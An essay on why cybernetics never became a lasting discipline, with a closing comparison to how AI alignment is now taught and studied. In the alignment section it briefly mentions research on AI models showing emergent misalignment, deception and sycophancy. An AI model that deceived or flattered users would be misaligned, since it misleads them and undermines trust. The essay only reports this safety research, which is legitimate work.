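The table is a better guide to where people went than to who influenced whom. Minsky told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, though he knew both, but he did acknowledge McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts. Von Neumann had used their artificial neurons in 1945 to describe the circuits of a computer. McCulloch therefore belongs in the first row at least as much as in the third, especially since neural networks came back. The second row reverses part of the history, because electrical engineers were designing feedback loops well before Wiener wrote about them, though his mathematics of noise did pass into their field.

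The traditions also differed in institutional support. The computer scientists and electrical engineers had departments full of undergraduates, while the other two traditions shared one small society.

Ashby does not appear in the table. The omission may be accidental, since Umpleby calls his list approximate and adds further groups, among them the systems scientists. But it is telling, because Ashby studied regulation in general, whether in a brain, a furnace or an army, and none of the four traditions takes that as its subject.

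### Absorbed or lost?

There is a strong case that cybernetics succeeded by dispersing into other fields. In a notebook entry titled *Cybernetics*, begun in the 1990s, the statistician Cosma Shalizi called it "a science which seems to have dissolved into the others". In his view, control in animals, machines and societies turned out to work quite differently in detail. They shared only very general principles, such as the need for feedback and for a channel to carry information, which people in many fields now took for granted. He writes that *Spikes*, a book on how neurons carry information, would once have been a masterwork of biological cybernetics but is now "just good neuroscience" with some borrowed tools.

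Ashby's own preface supports this view, since he wrote for people who would take cybernetics back to their own specialities.

The opposite view is common among people who want to revive the field. *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), from the ANU School of Cybernetics, argues that the change from cybernetics to AI meant fewer voices, fewer questions and many lost ideas. The School's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead, on the "tragedy of the cybernetic revolution". She meant that people had pursued computing and neglected the study of whole systems. In March 2026 Paul Pangaro of Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, launched the *Re-Braiding Cybernetics & AI Project* to bring the two fields together again, beginning with a session called "The Split". All three have a reason to think that something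 valuable was lost, since they offer to restore it, and they are vague about which ideas they mean.

The law of requisite variety makes a better test, because it is exact. Most control engineers did not learn it. Around the year 2000, however, several of them, including Wing Shing Wong and Roger Brockett, asked how much information a controller needs when it receives its measurements over a digital link. Suppose that an unstable system multiplies any error by λ at every step. If the controller knows the error to within a range of width w, that range grows to λw by the next step. A message of R bits can at best divide it into 2ᴿ equal parts and indicate the right one, which leaves λw/2ᴿ. The uncertainty shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than λ, so

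R > log₂ λ.

If a system's errors double at each step, its controller needs more than one bit of information per step to keep it stable, however well it is designed. This is Ashby's rule that a regulator can do no better than its capacity as a channel, reached more than forty years later from a different starting point. It improves on Ashby's version because an engineer can measure λ, the factor by which errors grow at each step, whereas Ashby had to infer the variety of the gusts from the fact that ships steer safely.

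Umpleby complains that people keep reinventing the key ideas of cybernetics because no university teaches them, and he names the Santa Fe Institute's work on complex systems as an example. The case of the digital link supports his complaint, but it also shows that reinvention can do little harm. The engineers found the result when they had a use for it, and in a form they could apply. But after the field dispersed, there was no group whose job was to notice that a theorem about control links and a chapter written for physiologists in 1956 concern the same thing.

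Shalizi has since moved a little in this direction. In 2021 he added a note to his entry, saying that it had been "a little harsh" and that he had been too optimistic in assuming that ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel were common knowledge wherever they were useful. Control engineers certainly have that idea. Shalizi's reading list now recommends Dan Davies's *The Unaccountability Machine*, a book about why large organizations make terrible decisions. Managers are among the people Ashby's general theory was supposed to reach.

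## Why cybernetics did not hold together: the explanations compared

Cybernetics had at least seven dedicated centres in universities and state institutes, and they fared very differently. The table compares their teaching, money, posts, problems and names.

| Case | What students learned | Who paid | Did the posts outlive the founders? | Shared problems | What graduates became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
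| Illinois, 1958 to mid-1970s | No set curriculum, apart from Ashby's one-year course | Mainly the US armed services | No | Within some groups | Engineers, communication scholars |
| Brunel, 1968 to early 1980s | General cybernetics, for postgraduates | A publisher, then the university | Only inside electrical engineering | On the master's course | Unclear |
| Reading, 1960s to 2010s | Mostly control, computing and electronics | The university | Yes, for decades | Those of engineering | Engineers, IT staff |
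| Canberra, since 2021 | How to question and build systems, for about 20 graduates a year | The university and sponsors | Too early to tell | Few | Data and AI staff |
| Soviet Union, since 1959 | Computing, automata, control | The state | Yes | In mathematics and computing | Programmers, mathematicians, engineers |
| East Germany, 1961 to 1991 | Little at its universities | The state | The institute closed with the state's academy | In computing and control | Many could not use their training |
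| Trondheim, since 1954 | Control, robotics, automation | The university | Yes | Those of control engineering | Engineers in *kybernetikk* |

An explanation of why the Illinois laboratory failed should also explain why Trondheim's department did not. Few do, because most writers on the subject had only the United States in mind.

### Disagreement about fundamentals

Umpleby suggests that American cybernetics broke up because it had never come together, and that its members never agreed on fundamentals. For the reason he relies on Eric Dent, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the systems fields at Umpleby's university in 1996. Dent held that these fields had extended ordinary science after the Second World War along eight dimensions. Their researchers could

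- study relationships instead of separate things
- treat a thing as a whole instead of taking it apart
- let cause and effect run in a circle, as in a feedback loop
- make the surroundings part of the explanation
- accept that some changes are impossible to predict
- explain order by the interaction of the parts, without a director
- allow for subjects who can think new thoughts
- include the observer in the description.

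In Dent's view, classical science did none of these things, while each systems field did some of them, in a different combination. The fields therefore asked different questions and developed separate methods and vocabularies. In *Underlying assumptions of several traditions in systems theory and cybernetics*, Dent and Umpleby (1998) applied the scheme to six fields, including cybernetics, general systems theory and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run an organization's activities well).

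The ratings rest on thin evidence. Solving for Pattern's *Eight dimensions of six systems traditions* (2012) reports that Dent and Umpleby judged each field by a single book. For cybernetics they chose *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987) by Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, both regular visitors to von Foerster's laboratory. Ashby's *Introduction* would probably have scored differently on the observer, whom von Foerster made central only in 1974, so the comparison misses the deepest disagreement within cybernetics. Umpleby conceded in a comment on the page that readers may rate a book differently, because authors seldom state their assumptions. Dent's *Similarities and Differences among the Sub-fields of Cybernetics and Systems Theory* (2005) claims only that the differences provide "some explanation" of why the fields grew apart.

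The disagreement was real. Von Foerster's research groups could not all understand one another, leading Soviet cyberneticians defined their subject in incompatible ways, and the American society lost most of its members when it committed itself to second-order cybernetics. But operations research lasted despite a similar disagreement. *The Origins and Purposes of Several Traditions in Systems Theory and Cybernetics* (Umpleby and Dent, 1999) recounts that two American founders of operations research, West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, wanted it to make organizations more effective, while most people who entered the field practised it as applied mathematics. The field is now well established in schools of engineering and management.

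Teaching may also produce agreement as much as it depends on it. Lecturers who set a common examination have to decide which answers are right. Von Foerster's laboratory had no curriculum for its first ten years, so it didn't have to decide. Brunel's master's course did settle on a core, much of it Ashby's, but this didn't save the department.

### Too much generality

In *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (Principia Cybernetica Web, January 1992), C. Joslyn and F. Heylighen blamed cyberneticians' ambitions. They argued that cyberneticians "stubbornly stick" to building theories that hold in every domain, while researchers in newer fields worked on particular applications such as expert systems, psychotherapy and pattern recognition. A general theory is harder to build, and it can leave theorists stuck in abstractions too remote from everyday life to test on a concrete problem.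 A biologist who meets a familiar idea under an unfamiliar general name may see no use in it.

Joslyn and Heylighen thought cybernetics deserved to be more popular, which makes their criticism of the field more credible. That criticism applies well to Ashby's exercise about the ship's bridge, where he inferred the variety of the gusts from the fact that ships steer safely. It also helps explain why Trondheim, which teaches only control, did better than Illinois.

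But operations research was general too. Its methods apply to warehouses, hospitals and air bases, and it got its first textbook, by Churchman, Ackoff and Leonard Arnoff, in 1957, a year after Ashby's. One of its best-known wartime problems was how large to make Atlantic convoys. If ships keep a fixed spacing, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, n, but the edge that destroyers must guard grows only as √n. A convoy four times as large therefore has an edge only twice as long, so each freighter needs half as much escort. But a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and several small convoys may slip past submarines more easily. An analyst can estimate both effects and recommend a convoy size, which the navy can check against its losses.

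Ashby's law applies just as widely but seldom ends in a recommendation of that kind. The difference mattered in East Germany, where cybernetics and operations research arrived during the same economic reforms. *Mathematik trifft auf Machtkalkül* (Vahrenkamp 2019), a history of both fields between 1962 and 1970, describes a boom in transport optimization, which was clearly useful to planners with fleets of lorries.

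Generality also had advantages. In *Vom Flugabwehrgeschütz zum niedlichen Roboter* ("From the anti-aircraft gun to the cute robot"), Lettkemann and Meister (2003) argue that the universal claims of cybernetics held its cooperation across disciplines together. Wiener and Bigelow's device for predicting an aircraft's path could not compete with simpler geometric predictors in laboratory trials, but it inspired joint projects on neural networks, reflexes and artificial senses. Lettkemann and Meister call such machines exemplary devices because each performs a concrete task and also serves as a focus for very general ideas. They think playful machines kept the tradition alive through the decades when cybernetics was marginal.

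Unlike exemplary devices, Kuhn's exemplars require the student to solve a problem. A visitor can watch one of Grey Walter's tortoises find its way round a chair, and be delighted, without learning to solve anything. Cybernetics had splendid machines but relatively few problems of middling difficulty, which may be why it was better at attracting people than at training them. The Moscow mathematicians had such problems, and their theorems about circuits were as abstract as anything in Ashby, so generality alone cannot explain why cybernetics did not hold together.

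### Home disciplines and retiring founders

Umpleby also observes that cyberneticians stayed in their home disciplines and that universities closed the programmes when the founders retired. One reason cyberneticians stayed may be that, as Jacobs (2013) writes in *In Defense of Disciplines*, every discipline ranks its topics and ambitious scholars learn to work on those near the top. A physiologist who spent five years on the general theory of regulation would have been doing work that few physiologists considered central. The result, as Joslyn and Heylighen describe it, was that most cyberneticians trained in one traditional specialty and applied themselves to one or two others, so they picked up cybernetics piecemeal.

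In Britain, some of the founders did not want an institution. Malapi-Nelson (2015) reports in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, a doctoral thesis on the collapse of cybernetics, that Ashby was open to turning the Ratio Club into a more formal society, perhaps with a journal. Other members strongly opposed the idea. The club also expected a member to resign if he became another member's boss. These rules were good for frank conversation, but they left the club unable to offer anyone a career.

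Every new field, however, recruits its first members from older ones. Churchman and Ackoff began as philosophers, and McCarthy as a mathematician. Fields differ in where their second generation finds work. Computer science departments could hire the students of Newell and Simon, while von Foerster's students had to look to engineering and communication.

Founders' retirements explain much less. Reading still had its department four decades after Fellgett received his chair, the Kiev institute outlived Glushkov, and Canberra's School has continued under new leadership since Bell stepped down as director. Brunel merged its department under a rule about size, and George left as part of the same change. Only Illinois fits the pattern, and there the funding ended before von Foerster left. Saying that the programmes closed when their founders retired also comes close to restating that cybernetics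 did not become a lasting discipline, because it does not explain why the universities did not appoint successors.

### Money, and the quarrel of 1951

The loss of military money, which many American cyberneticians blame on the Mansfield Amendment, fits only the Illinois case in the table. Brunel suffered from general cuts to universities and Reading from a deficit. In the Soviet bloc, the state kept funding cybernetics for decades. The explanation also has trouble accounting for artificial intelligence, which kept growing after Congress restricted ARPA's research spending. American cybernetics was vulnerable because it depended on a few sponsors, and the amendment only determined which of them left and when.

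Malapi-Nelson objects that cybernetics went wrong too early for Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* to have been the cause. In the account he criticizes, the book discredited neural networks and AI then took the research money, leaving cybernetics with nothing. But the book came out in 1969, while the last Macy conference was in 1953, and both Wiener and von Neumann had dropped out by 1951. Part of the earlier trouble was personal. In 1951 Wiener suddenly broke off relations with McCulloch, Walter Pitts and their friend Jerome Lettvin. Lettvin later blamed Wiener's wife, who he believed had contrived the break by making a false accusation against them. Pitts, who had regarded Wiener almost as a father, burned his doctoral research on three-dimensional neural networks and never finished the degree.

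This did real damage to a small group that depended on friendship, but it cannot explain events in Reading or Kiev, or even most of those in America. Cybernetics acquired nearly all its institutions after 1954, when Malapi-Nelson considers it to have died. They include von Foerster's laboratory, which he treats as a different project under the old name and says closed in 1970, several years too early. The date of 1954 is reasonable for the end of the founders' conversation, but the attempt to build a discipline had hardly begun by then.

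Malapi-Nelson's own explanation is that two lines of thought undermined the theory from within. Ashby stretched the idea of a machine to cover learning and adaptation, and von Neumann came to doubt that McCulloch and Pitts's networks could model the brain. The institutional record neither supports nor refutes this philosophical explanation, since a student at Reading could become a competent engineer without holding a view on the nature of machines.

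### Competition from fields with clearer jobs

Competition for students and jobs fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Computer science drew most of the undergraduates in Reading's school. The Illinois graduates built careers in fields with other names. In East Germany, young people who had studied cybernetics in the Soviet Union came home to find no use for it. Trondheim is the exception, because students of *kybernetikk* there do not have to choose between the subject and a job.

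The explanation is weaker for Brunel and Canberra, which taught people who already had degrees. The proposed cause affected them only indirectly, by keeping the departments small.

Computer science offered clear jobs because companies were buying computers, a reason unrelated to the merits of Ashby's ideas. That demand explains why computer science grew, but not why its teachers left requisite variety out of the syllabus. They taught plenty of other theory that no employer asked for, including the results of Gödel and Turing on what machines cannot do.

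### Fashion and scientific standing

In Ronald Kline's history of American cybernetics, popularity is a large part of the explanation. According to Ingwersen's review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Kline shows that cybernetics suffered "dilution and distortion" as it spread through the social sciences in the 1950s, from theories of learning to management and military strategy. Many first-generation physical scientists and mathematicians responded with "boundary work", trying to separate proper science from its imitations. By the 1980s "cyber" had become a prefix for almost anything, and "information" had replaced it as the word used to describe the age.

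Wiener himself helped set limits on the field. In 1948 he warned that friends who hoped to cure society with his methods showed "an excessive optimism", because he believed social behaviour was too unpredictable for the mathematics. This put him at odds with the anthropologists and sociologists who were among the most enthusiastic members of the Macy group, so the founders disagreed about the field's scope almost from the start.

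The loss of standing is easy to document. Stichweh notes in *Automaten* that a 16,695-page international encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences, published in 2001, has an article on cyborgs but none on cybernetics or Wiener. Its one related entry, on sociocybernetics, covers only the second-order work after 1970. But an encyclopedia from 2001 cannot show whether cybernetics lost its academic posts because scholars had stopped respecting it, or whether they stopped respecting it because it had lost the posts. Ingwersen thinks Kline underrates the later influence of second-order cybernetics on the humanities in continental Europe, where its reputation has recovered somewhat.

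Fashion had the opposite effect in the Soviet Union. Enthusiasm for cybernetics there drew in linguists, geneticists and lawyers with little in common, but it also led to institutes that outlasted it. In Canberra the old name helped a new school stand out. Artificial intelligence has gone through cycles of exaggerated hope and public disappointment without losing its departments. Being fashionable probably hurts a field most when it has few posts of its own, because then nobody has the job of keeping up its standards.

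### A model of how disciplines begin

Schramm (2005), surveying the literature in *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, found that cybernetics had a programmatic core that amounted to a kind of disciplinary paradigm, yet did not become a discipline. He argued that existing models of how disciplines develop do not include such a case and that a new model is needed. Segal (2001) had similar difficulty classifying cybernetics in *Kybernetik in der DDR*. He called it a discipline but immediately added that the term was inexact and rather missed the point.

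Schramm's finding seems to contradict Umpleby's claim about fundamentals, but the two were probably looking at different things. Cyberneticians broadly agreed on a programme of explaining control in animals and machines by feedback and information, but not on which problems to solve next. The shared programme was enough to start a series of conferences, but doctoral students needed specific problems to work on.

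One of the best-known models of the kind Schramm had in mind comes from Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, a study of psychology. They argued that the ideas for a new science can be available for a long time without much happening. Growth begins when some people see in those ideas a new occupation for themselves. In the nineteenth century this happened in Germany, and Ben-David and Collins gave three conditions for it:

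1. Physiologists and philosophers both held academic posts and were not amateurs.
2. Chances of promotion were better in philosophy, so physiologists had a reason to move there.
3. Physiology had the higher scientific standing, so those who moved kept their experimental methods and applied them to philosophers' questions.

The career of Wilhelm Wundt, who founded experimental psychology at Leipzig, illustrates the model. He qualified in medicine and worked as assistant to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz from 1858 to 1865. When Helmholtz left Heidelberg in 1871, the university passed Wundt over as his replacement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*. Wundt took a chair of philosophy at Zürich in 1874 and another at Leipzig in 1875. The historian Dorothy Ross challenged parts of the general account in 1967, but the sequence of Wundt's posts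 is not in doubt.

The model fits cybernetics surprisingly well. Ashby did his early work as a hospital psychiatrist, and the Ratio Club was deliberately amateur, so Britain at first did not meet the first condition. The American founders did not meet the second. Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch already had good posts, and after the war universities were hiring engineers and mathematicians in large numbers, so almost nobody had to become a cybernetician to advance their career.

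Soviet geneticists did have a reason to move into cybernetics, but they wanted safety from Lysenko, not a new occupation. The model therefore predicts that they would return to genetics when he fell, as they did.

Wundt also had an advantage that the three conditions do not cover. German universities already had chairs of philosophy, so his students could apply for existing posts. A student of von Foerster's who wanted a chair of cybernetics first had to persuade a university to create one, as Brunel and Reading had done for George and Fellgett.

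Schramm's complaint is therefore only partly right. Ben-David and Collins can explain why a field with ideas never gets started, since they compared Germany with France and Britain, where similar ideas did not at first lead to a new discipline. They explain less well how a field gains chairs, degrees and students and then loses them, as happened at Brunel and Reading. Their model also does not cover an institute founded by decree, like East Berlin's. Schramm thought a new model should cover what happens when governments short of money stop universities from keeping up their smaller subjects, which is roughly what happened at Brunel.

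### What the cases can separate

The seven cases rule out some explanations as general ones. The loss of military money, the quarrel among the founders and the retirement of a leader apply almost only to the United States, though they help explain when and how the American effort ended. Being fashionable helped cybernetics in some places and hurt it in others, depending on what institutions already existed.

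The effects of disagreement, generality and competition for jobs are much harder to separate, because the three nearly always occur together. Each place that taught an agreed body of problems for a long time did so by narrowing cybernetics to engineering, computing or mathematics. Narrowing it also gave students exercises with definite answers and gave employers a reason to hire those students. Trondheim would therefore count as evidence for all three explanations. One of them may still have been the main cause. If it was jobs, for example, lecturers would have narrowed the syllabus to suit employers, and agreement would have followed.

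Telling these explanations apart would take a department that taught regulation in general, as Ashby did, to large classes of undergraduates, with an agreed set of problems and a recognized profession for graduates to enter. Brunel's master's degree came closest, but its students were part-time and already had degrees in other subjects, and nobody tried the same thing with school-leavers.

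## What an early textbook shows about a young field, with AI alignment as the test

Someone who learns that a young field already has a good textbook might conclude any of three things:

- The field is guaranteed to last.
- The field is more likely to last than one without a textbook.
- The experts in the field agree with one another.

Cybernetics shows that an early textbook does not guarantee a lasting discipline. Ashby published a clear book with graded exercises in 1956, and in most countries the field still did not last as a discipline. But few people would defend a guarantee if pressed. Most rely on the claim that a textbook makes a lasting discipline more likely. One failure is weak evidence against that, just as one dry day is weak evidence against a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain.

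### How much a textbook should change the odds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of fields that lasted had an early textbook, as did 60 per cent of those that dispersed. Among 200 new fields, half of which will last, 90 of the lasting fields and 60 of the others would have textbooks. A field with a textbook would then have a 90 in 150 chance of lasting, so learning about the textbook should raise the estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of the dispersed fields had textbooks too, the chance would be 90 in 180, and the estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

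An early textbook is evidence that a field will last only if lasting fields had one more often than fields that died out. A historian who finds early textbooks in physics, chemistry and economics has learned something about fields that lasted, but can't judge how strong that evidence is without also looking at fields that most people have forgotten.

On the original numbers, a missing textbook would be much stronger evidence about whether a field will last than an existing one. Fifty of the 200 fields have no textbook, and only ten of those last, so learning that a field has no textbook lowers its chance of lasting from 50 to 20 per cent. This fits Kuhn's remark that reliance on textbooks always accompanies a first paradigm, which makes a textbook something like a minimum requirement.

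In the same example, cybernetics alone changes the estimate very little. If the rate of 60 per cent came from 20 dispersed fields, 12 of them with textbooks, adding cybernetics would make it 13 out of 21. The chance that a field with a textbook will last would then drop from 60 to 59 per cent.

Cybernetics is better evidence against the claim that an early textbook shows agreement, because historians can check the record, and experts disagreed while Ashby's book was on sale. Reviewers objected to his vocabulary, Soviet cyberneticians defined the field in incompatible ways, and Glushkov's 1966 textbook had few problems in common with Ashby's. Ashby worked in a psychiatric hospital and needed nobody's consent to write an introduction. Several textbooks by authors who had not worked together would be stronger evidence of agreement if they set much the same exercises and gave the same answers.

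### Two objections to the example

Cybernetics is interesting because it had a good textbook and dispersed anyway. But because we chose it for that outcome, it can't show how common the outcome is. A fairer study would list the fields that began in the 1940s and 1950s before looking up what became of them.

Cybernetics and its neighbouring fields allow a crude version of that study. Control engineering had textbooks by the late 1940s and operations research had one in 1957, and both fields lasted. Artificial intelligence also lasted, although its textbooks came only in the 1970s. Systems theory had no comparable textbook and, like cybernetics, never became a lasting discipline. So two of the three lasting fields had an early textbook, as did one of the two that dispersed. On these figures, an early textbook would raise a field's chance of lasting from 50 to 57 per cent, or to 67 per cent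 if the 1963 AI anthology counts as a textbook. This is weak evidence, because reclassifying one book changes the result so much and because the five fields were chosen only for being neighbours.

The other objection is that Ashby wrote for physiologists and psychologists who meant to stay in their own professions, whereas lecturers usually write degree-course textbooks because they already have students. To see why this matters, we can split the textbooks in the invented numbers into these two kinds, keeping the totals as before.

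| Invented example | Lasting fields | Dispersed fields | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook for a degree course | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Only an introduction for other professions | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| No textbook | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Ashby's preface would have made a reader in 1956 who knew these rates slightly less confident about cybernetics. The objection is a good one, and it limits what his book can show about textbooks written for existing courses. Brunel built part of a master's degree on Ashby's chapters and then lost its department, so a degree course with suitable teaching material doesn't guarantee that a field will last either.

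### Who alignment's textbooks are for

Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Universities often teach it under the broader name of AI safety. Roger Grosse taught a course on it at the University of Toronto in early 2024, and wrote in *About This Course* that he believed it was only the fifth regular one at a major university. There are now many more courses and at least two textbooks.

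The closest equivalent to Ashby's book is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks wrote it for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates, but also for readers who have studied neither AI nor philosophy. Alignment takes up one section of one of its eight chapters, and the rest of the book covers safety engineering, complex systems, welfare economics, game theory and governance. Hendrycks chose frameworks general enough to apply to people, companies, states and AI systems, an ambition similar to Ashby's. He wrote that he did not intend the book to be definitive, because research on AI risk is new and changing quickly.

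Its chapters end with recommended reading, and the quizzes and discussion questions are on the book's website. Students in the Center for AI Safety's own course spend the last four weeks on projects of their choice. In 2025 the winning projects included one on a training algorithm under adversarial attack and one on the future of Chinese computing. Both are reasonable topics, but students who chose them would have solved few of the same problems.

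The other textbook is the *AI Safety Atlas*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes online. A proposal for the book on the funding site Manifund described existing courses as relying on "a patchwork of many external links" to blog posts and papers, which the book was meant to replace with one continuous text. According to CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, the École normale supérieure in France and the University of British Columbia have been adding the material to their courses.

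Neither textbook has replaced the patchwork. UMass Amherst's spring 2026 graduate course "AI Alignment" (*CS 690S*) had no textbook, and its lecturer, Scott Niekum, chose to survey the methods rather than adhere to one definition of alignment. The Fields Institute in Toronto has a *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on the mathematics of AI safety, ending this December, that lists Hendrycks's book only as a suggested reading. It also suggests material from Iliad, whose month-long alignment course for mathematicians and physicists includes exercises and solutions.

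### Exercises with agreed answers

Lecturers mostly grade students on projects.

| Course | Reading | What students are graded on |
|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, spring 2026 | Papers | Critiques of papers, programming and quizzes (20% each), a project (40%) |
| Harvard, autumn 2025 | Papers | Recreating published results, then a paper and poster |
| Fields Institute, autumn 2026 | Two suggested texts | A final project |
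| A Japanese university, 2024 | Suggested articles and blogs | Attendance (20%), a team presentation (30%), a project (50%) |

The Japanese course comes from Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, who designed it without programming exercises for students of mixed backgrounds.

Harvard's course shows how a project can still have a checkable answer. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by its head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people expressed interest and about 70 took the course. To get in, applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave much more widely. For the midterm, students reproduced one of five papers with a small change of their own. The teaching assistant liked having students reproduce a paper's main figure because it was hard to do and easy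 to verify.

The most complete set of shared exercises comes from the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week coding bootcamp in London for people who can already program. One topic is how a language model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, and researchers have traced which internal parts of the model produce it. Participants can switch those parts off and see whether the model still gets the name right. Two people who disagree can rerun the test, as two engineers could with a tank of water and a heater.

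These exercises come close to Kuhn's exemplars, and some also appear elsewhere. ARENA and the Fields Institute both teach linear probes, simple tests for whether a model's internal activity carries a given piece of information. Both also teach training from human feedback, as does UMass Amherst. The courses overlap most in the parts of alignment that are a branch of machine learning.

ARENA's staff also choose topics differently from ordinary textbook authors. *How ARENA course material gets made* says a good subject should be "currently active", and its author left out causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, partly because research on it had slowed. Textbooks usually keep influential old results because every newcomer needs them. ARENA's policy makes sense in a field that moves this fast, but students a few years apart may do quite different exercises. ARENA tells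 teachers that the five units in its newest chapter don't depend on one another, so a student can start with any of them.

### Revisions and jobs

No revised edition or successor ever replaced Ashby's textbook, whereas alignment's teaching materials change quickly. ARENA added its new chapter on alignment science between its early 2026 and summer courses. Iliad plans to keep its material up to date online. Hendrycks's book is still in its first print edition, but the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* website offers a shorter, updated version as a free Coursera course.

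A revised textbook is a sign that a field is active, since someone cared enough to revise it and others wanted the new edition. But a field can revise its textbooks without accumulating knowledge. When knowledge accumulates, new editions keep much of the old material, as a physics textbook in its tenth edition still contains most of the problems from its first.

Alignment differs most from cybernetics in the jobs its students want. Ashby expected a physiologist who studied cybernetics to go back to physiology. ARENA's participants are often trying to leave epidemiology, neuroscience or particle physics, and ARENA selects applicants partly by how likely they are to go into AI safety rather than general AI development. Ben-David and Collins thought a new science grows when people see a new occupation in it, and ARENA's participants evidently see one in alignment.

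It is harder to say whether the course gets them there. In the summer of 2026 ARENA had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. On the last day, six had confirmed full-time posts in AI safety or alignment, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the course. Hiring figures for the winter course were similar. Of its 29 participants, four were being considered for jobs and 24 were applying or planning to apply. The last day is too early to judge a course by these figures. Some people do make the move. Liza Tennant, a former participant, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind and returned to lecture at both 2026 courses.

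Most of those jobs are in companies, government institutes and non-profit organizations. A lasting discipline also needs people who train the next generation, but ARENA attracts academics who want to leave universities. Universities are opening degrees in subjects close to alignment. Imperial College London has an MSc in AI, economics and policy, which combines technical training with law and governance, according to Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*. *A new MSc where you can lead the governance of AI* announces a University of Oxford degree in law, governance and AI. The *AI Evaluation Programme* aims to turn evaluation and safety into a "formal academic discipline", with an MSc to follow. Graduates of all three may work on AI safety without calling themselves alignment researchers.

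### Do alignment researchers agree?

Researchers and teachers in AI alignment seem to agree on the field's broad outline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives its first two parts to assessing risk and building trustworthy systems. Phan and colleagues compared courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and found that all of them cover how AI works, then safety concepts, then testing models and proposing remedies. They chose the courses as illustrations, so others may differ.

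The courses differ in how much theory they teach. A reader commenting on *How educational courses help build fields* noted that BlueDot Impact, which runs large introductory courses, had dropped agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals. The Fields Institute spends a week on agency and decision theory.

The early cyberneticians also agreed on an outline, but not on which problems to work on next. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked alignment researchers a similar question. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, had written three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Four people scored each set of three alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used the scores to build a test of 92 pairs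 of proposals, and they estimate that experienced researchers match its answers 77 per cent of the time.

This figure measures agreement only on cases that one expert already thought were clear, so it is not the rate at which alignment experts agree in general. The "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's preference, and a pair got into the test only if that researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well other people would do, Baig and colleagues took the two researchers who had not talked to that person, picked one of their scores at random for each proposal, and treated the higher score as a preference. After they left out ties, this gave a preference for 85 pairs. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but these were also pairs that the first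 researcher thought were clear.

Before the discussion and the filtering, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was 49 per cent after discussion, and reached 68 per cent only among judgments that people felt strongly confident about after talking.

These low figures don't prove that the researchers were guessing. Suppose each pair of proposals has a better one, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

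p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.53 when p is about 0.62. Ten people who were each right 62 per cent of the time would agree with one another only slightly more often than chance. But 62 per cent is a modest score when there are only two options.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers disagreed about what would happen, for example whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17 per cent one of them had misread the proposal. Better writing would prevent the misreadings. Shared training in solved problems might reduce the differences in expectation, if the field had enough settled results to train people on.

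The study's main weakness for the present purpose is that it does not compare alignment with another field. Reviewers of grant applications in old and successful sciences also disagree a great deal, so a figure near 50 per cent may reflect the difficulty of judging proposals more than the state of alignment. One model wrote all the proposals and filtered them for quality, so the differences between them may have been small. All ten researchers came from two organizations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation, so they were probably more alike than researchers across the field. To find out whether alignment has exemplars, someone should have researchers from different laboratories mark the same student exercises and then compare the marks. The researchers might agree closely on the marks even if they disagreed about what to work on next.

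### Laboratories, money and one technology

Cyberneticians compared brains, thermostats, factories and armies, and had to work out what these had in common. Alignment researchers mostly study one technology, neural networks, and especially large language models. A student can download such a model and repeat a published experiment on it, whereas few of Ashby's readers could have built a homeostat. Harvard reimbursed each group for up to about $50 for the smaller project and $500 for the final one, and most spent much less. Depending on one technology is also a risk, because many of the exercises would lose their point if companies started building AI in some other way.

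Companies that build AI employ people to work on alignment, which no industry did for the general theory of regulation. Baig and colleagues did their work at Anthropic, as did Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who tested how well AI agents could reduce ten measurable failures in a target model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For comparison, they gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours on the same tests. Ashby's textbook lacked medium-sized problems like these, with scores on which laboratories can compete. But AI agents can already make progress on them. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target model. Young scientists usually learn their trade on problems of this size, and if agents solve them more cheaply, laboratories may hire fewer beginners. The cyberneticians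 lost students to fields with better jobs, but they did not have to compete with the machines they studied.

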